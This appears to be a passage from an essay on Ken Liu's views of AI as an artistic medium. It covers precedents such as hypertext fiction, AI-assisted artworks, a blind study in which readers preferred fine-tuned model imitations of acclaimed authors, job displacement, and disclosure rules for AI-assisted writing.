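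But if invented points of view are enough, novels already do what Liu wants from the noematograph, and usually much better. Manovich (2025), in *artificial subjectivity*, notes that modernist writers found ways to put the workings of an individual consciousness on the page, and that progress in such techniques seems to have stopped about fifty years ago. A new machine could help restart it. The novel also can't let the reader change the point of view and have the text rewrite itself, which is roughly what Liu did with the poem.

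### One success and several disappointments

Even if the noematograph is everything Liu says it is, the history of film doesn't show that it will succeed. People remember the Lumière screening because cinema followed. Audiences at the first demonstrations of many forgotten inventions also couldn't imagine what would come of them, and most of those inventions led to nothing.

Chiang's example is hypertext fiction, in which readers click links to choose their way through a story. Enthusiasts in the 1980s and 1990s expected it to change literature, and some of them did interesting work, but it remained a niche form. He expects generative AI in creative writing to end up like scanography, art made with digital scanners, which most people have never heard of. Another of his examples, the electric guitar, favours Liu, because nobody foresaw what it would do for music and it gave rise to whole new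 genres. But it didn't let anyone play faster or skip the years of practice, which is mostly what AI companies advertise.

In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), the historian and novelist Ada Palmer argues that generative AI, like the internet and the mobile phone, is one stage of a single computer revolution. If so, the choice of precedent looks even more open, and the fairest comparison may be with earlier attempts to create new art forms with computers. Those include hypertext fiction but also video games, so the record is far from hopeless.

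It is too early to count the lack of an AI masterpiece against Liu's argument. Film-makers took about twenty or thirty years after 1895 to work out most of the language of cinema, and capable text and image generators have existed for about six years.

The most interesting candidate from 2026 is an enormous, surreal close-up of insects by the artist Paul Freeman. In *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, Heer (2026) describes visiting Freeman while he was making it during a controversial ten-week residency at Calgary's Central Library. Freeman started with a small picture, divided it into four, slowly expanded each part, and kept going, generating many variations and adjusting the results in Photoshop.

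The software ran on his own computer, and no company had designed it for him. He had told AI systems, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to build it, although he had never before opened a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. This is a problem for Chiang's commercial argument. OpenAI may never want to serve customers like Miller, but an artist who can describe the controls he needs can now have AI write them. It's also close to what Liu had asked for three months earlier.

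By Liu's definitions, Freeman has shown that an artist can practise a craft with AI as a tool, but not necessarily that AI is a new medium. In the 1990s he made wall-sized works with photocopiers, preferably older ones, by dividing a collage into a grid, enlarging each piece, and repeating the process until the copier introduced strange artifacts. He made his insects the same way with a better machine, and the result is a very large picture that visitors can look at without taking part.

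## Whether AI replaces authors, and what Liu advises writers to do

A new art form may take decades to arrive, and it would do little for people who earn their living in the old ones. On Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, Liu said there was "no question" that machines will take many jobs in the parts of the arts that rely on cliché.

He means this only partly as an insult. People who buy Christmas decorations know exactly what they want, and Liu himself used to read *Dungeons & Dragons* novels, which he calls formulaic. He also cites romances written to a publisher's strict formula. People crave such things, and he expects machines to become far better than humans at making them. Hsu asked whether he could enjoy a new *Star Wars* villain if he didn't know that Disney's AI had invented it. Liu, who has written a *Star Wars* book, said he could and wouldn't mind. He pointed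 out that people in East Asia have long contemplated rocks worn into interesting shapes by erosion, so something with no author can still move people.

Liu treats what happens to the people who write the romances as a separate question. Societies chose to pay artists through the market, and he thinks they should find another way to give people an income if machines take the paid work. He calls keeping the machines out so that humans can go on doing repetitive work "a horrible, horrible answer". He raises the objection that people also get a sense of purpose from their jobs, and replies that a society where people have to find their purpose in reproducing clichés has already failed them.

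This doesn't help a romance writer who has rent due next month, and many romance writers would deny that they reproduce clichés. Most books mix formula and invention anyway. Mystery readers expect a body and a solution, but the novelist can do something entirely new in between.

### A language for one writer

Liu expects authors to survive because he thinks the good ones do a different job from machines. He told Hsu that anyone worth reading has to invent their own language. Emily Dickinson didn't write in generic nineteenth-century American English, and Stephen King has his own way of building sentences and using song lyrics. Liu thinks a language model is headed in the opposite direction because it learns which words are likely to come next. He also thinks artists follow their own visions rather than satisfying users' wishes as machines do.

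His other reason is that the models are intelligent but not wise. He told ChinaTalk that it makes no sense to deny the intelligence of something that can pass the bar exam. But he thinks the models lack wisdom because their only access to the world is through language, which he considers a mere shadow of it. Many models now also process images and sound, though Liu could reply that these too are only traces of the world.

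But a novel's readers also have only the words. Liu told The Star that at least half of the story a reader experiences comes from the reader. If so, readers could presumably supply their half when a machine writes the words, much as they do with a rock. A model's lack of wisdom may well make its books worse, but readers may not notice.

Liu also recommends the French critic Roland Barthes as a guide to language models. Barthes held that a modern writer only recombines earlier writing, and Liu calls the language model a realisation of the great dictionary of past writing that Barthes imagined. This seems to undercut Liu's first argument, because if every writer only recombines, it is unclear how any of them can invent a language.

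Liu can hold both views if invention consists of choosing which combinations of words to keep. Dickinson used ordinary English words and the metres of familiar hymns, but nobody else had her sense of which combinations to keep. This fits Liu's complaint that models of him have no access to the sentences he rejected. It also makes the difference between writers and models less absolute than he sometimes suggests, because a model can also learn to choose.

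### Looking backward at the *Odyssey*

In March 2026 Liu discussed AI with the journalists Karen Hao and Vauhini Vara on a PEN America panel at a writers' conference in Baltimore. He gave the example of the scene in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus and his son Telemachus kill the enslaved women who have slept with Penelope's suitors. The classicist Emily Wilson used the word "rape" there in her 2017 translation. Liu suggested that a model trained on all the past translations probably wouldn't use it. A reader who compared the model's version with Homer's original could then see a bias that earlier translators had built into the language.

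Hao replied that AI would never have made Wilson's choice. She said Wilson drew on social and moral progress and added to it, while AI relies only on the past. She advised people to avoid AI in any art meant to criticise and improve society. Liu agreed that a language model is designed to do the opposite of what a writer tries to do. PEN America doesn't report that he accepted her advice, and his example would make little sense if he had.

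Both rely on the fact that averaging earlier translations produces a poor translation but a good record of the translators' habits.

The example may already be out of date, because models can now learn from Wilson's translation and from everything people have written about it. Liu's experiment with the Tang poem also suggests a way around the problem. Someone could ask the model to translate as a person who refuses to soften what happened to the women, and it might well use Wilson's word. But someone would first have to want that version, which is most of what Hao was defending.

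Her broader claim, that AI can only look backward, is too strong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No earlier text contained the proof. In mathematics a computer can check every step, so a system can try many approaches and keep whatever works. No program can confirm that "rape" was the right word, so the proof doesn't settle whether a model can be original in literature.

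Liu is less categorical than Hao. He told The Star that AI's insights into protein folding are original. He doesn't think language models as currently built can make entirely new leaps, but he is a materialist and sees no reason why some other kind of AI couldn't.

### What readers choose when they don't know the author

In a talk in Singapore, Liu questioned whether art has to be original. He said that the older Western theory was that art copies, and that Walter Scott praised Jane Austen for "copying from nature". According to the Daily Tribune, he said that human and machine copying differ in their process. A human copyist takes time and interprets along the way, but "the machine has only the result".

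Someone who buys a book gets only the result too. Can they tell the difference?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate writing programmes, with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each writer and model received a detailed description of a passage and wrote up to 450 words of it in the style of one of fifty acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. The 28 writers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated readers also judged pairs, bringing the total to 10,920 judgments.

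When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that they did so in 82.7% of cases. The general readers already thought the AI passages were better written. After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of thirty authors, the experts preferred the AI passages too.

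| Estimated chance of choosing the fine-tuned AI | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| For quality of writing | 58% | 70% |
| For closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The experts' 74% means the AI won a little under three times for every loss. Chakrabarty and colleagues also express this result as an odds ratio of 8.16, which is easy to misread as eight wins for every loss. The ratio is higher because it divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's, which counts the same advantage twice. The experts' preference on quality, 58 to 42, is fairly modest.

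The amount of text from each author made almost no difference. Robo_ken had to learn to spell from Liu's fiction before it could learn anything about his style. A large model already knows English, so a few books may be enough to teach it one author's style.

The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the labour of turning raw text into a novel, which is most of the work and which nobody in the experiment attempted.

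There are other reasons for caution. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality, so their 70% reflects scattered individual tastes. The human writers were imitating someone else, which they had not trained to do. On the other hand, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models may do better.

Every author in the experiment had also already invented the language that the model copied, so the results can't show that a model would have come up with Han Kang's prose before she did. They do suggest that anyone with her books and $81 can now produce short passages that pass for it, and copyright doesn't protect style. Liu may be right that inventing a language keeps the art alive and makes a writer worth reading, but he may be wrong to find this reassuring, because it doesn't stop someone else from selling a cheap copy.

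A month after the paper appeared, Liu told The Star that YouTube has thousands of videos on how to write a novel with AI, but "not a single one" in which someone recommends an AI-written story they really liked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people may like such stories without knowing that AI wrote them. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, caught 97% of the passages from the ordinary models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues add that AI-generated books have already become popular on Kindle. Still, their experiment asked readers to choose the better of two short passages, and did not test whether they would enjoy a whole AI-written novel or recommend it to a friend.

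In interviews with 21 of the expert writers after they learned what they had chosen, many said they no longer trusted their own taste. Some moved toward the view that writing matters for its process and intention, whatever the quality of the result, which is close to what Liu said in Singapore. That view is a good reason to care who wrote a book, provided that readers can find out, even if it sounds like consolation from people who have just lost a blind test.

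### People made to work like machines

Liu told ChinaTalk that he sees a greater danger in people treating other people as machines than in replacement by AI. He thinks this treatment began long before AI. The assembly line reduced workers to parts that repeated one motion, and call centres later mechanised conversation by telling staff to follow a script instead of using their own judgement or sympathy.

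Liu returned to this in his 2026 conversation with the historian Ada Palmer. Forty years ago, he said, customer service workers were respected professionals. Employers gradually turned their work into scripts, which made it easy to replace the human with a language model. Liu calls this the "gradual mechanization of humans" and sees the anger at Silicon Valley as part of a much older loss of meaning and dignity.

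The account fits call centres well. It also fits formula romance, since a publisher who hands out a strict plot has already scripted the novelist's work, much as call centres scripted their staff's. It is less convincing for illustrators or translators. AI can now imitate their work because it was trained on what they made, although nobody had first reduced that work to a script.

The plot of *All That We See or Seem* draws on the scam compounds of the Golden Triangle, in the border regions of Thailand and Burma, where traffickers hold people captive and make them defraud strangers. Liu expects AI to create a new motive for such forced labour. As bots fill the internet, he expects people to value contact with real humans more, and social media companies to look for ways to prove that their users are real. Anyone who wants to manipulate the public will then need real humans to do it, and enslaving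 people will be the cheapest way to get them.

The same premium on human work is supposed to save authors. It depends on readers or companies being able to tell humans from machines, and the detection results make that doubtful for short texts. If nobody can tell, the traffickers and everyone else have less reason to want human writers.

Liu blames companies for much of this but defends the technology. At the PEN America panel he said that people can criticise OpenAI and Google and still value what language models reveal about how we use words. He told ChinaTalk that AI companies offer agents to handle a customer's email and calendar, but that the customer is really the company's agent, sent out to collect data the company could not otherwise get.

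Robo_ken shows that the technology can be separated from the companies that sell it, but it was barely coherent. The capable models come from companies that took many books without permission. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a judge's finding that Anthropic acquired at least five million from LibGen, a pirate library. A writer who uses such a model can disapprove of the company but is still its customer. In his interview with Lee, Liu cautioned against rushing to regulate AI, warning that policies may "prematurely optimize for the wrong thing" while scientists still don't understand what the models are doing.

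On the panel, Vara objected to talk of AI as destiny. She said that companies that call their future inevitable are trying to bring it about by announcing it, and that anyone who repeats the claim is doing their publicity for them. Liu similarly told Palmer that people who want power like to present themselves as mere agents of history. That criticism applies rather well to his own claim that there is "no question" about the jobs.

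### Craft and disclosure

Liu advises writers to practise. He told Lee that ideas are easy to come by and execution is everything, and that he would never want to write by telling someone else to do it, because the writing itself is the most fun part. Writers can move away from the kinds of work that AI dominates, learn a craft that uses AI, or do both. He told Hsu that a student in a writing programme might well fool him by handing in a model's work, but would gain nothing, since the student came to develop a language of their own.

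Liu is enthusiastic about students who use the machines for something other than writing stories. Some trained one language model on CNN transcripts and another on Fox News transcripts. Such models place similar words close together, so the students could trace a path from "Mexico" to "America" in each and compare the words along the way. The result shows something about the two channels that would be hard to see by watching them.

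Liu told The Star that people should do what interests them and then work out how to get paid for it. He called trying to predict which jobs will be safe "a loser's game". Programming looked secure when he started, and AI is now taking many of the junior jobs. He is right about that, but he wrote on the side for about twenty years while earning a salary from software and law, and a young writer would do better to follow that example than his advice.

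Liu wants detailed disclosure whenever AI contributes to a work. He finds a label that admits only to "some AI" meaningless, because it could cover anything from a spelling check to a whole chapter. He wants authors to say which sentences a machine adjusted and which passages it drafted before they rewrote them, so that readers can judge how much of the work came from a person with something to say. He has no patience with people who win a prize with hidden AI text and present it as a triumph for the machine, and he told Hsu that they "just successfully lied".

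Liu follows his own rule. In the author's note to "50 Things", he identifies the machine's share of the text, and he says he never publishes AI text without identifying it. He doesn't draft with AI, but he uses it as a crude beta reader to get comments on work in progress. The rule's weakness is that dishonest writers won't follow it, and detectors may not catch them.

In December 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, which runs the Nebula Awards, announced a policy close to Liu's approach. Authors who had used language models could compete if they disclosed it. After an outcry, the association barred any work written even partly by a large language model and any work whose author had used one at any point in the writing.

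Those rules would probably exclude a new story made the way Liu made "50 Things", since a machine wrote about a tenth of that story. Liu could argue that a network trained on one man's fiction, one letter at a time, is not a *large* language model, but he could not make that argument for his Wordcraft story. A strict reading of the rules might even exclude a story he wrote entirely himself and then showed to an AI for comments.
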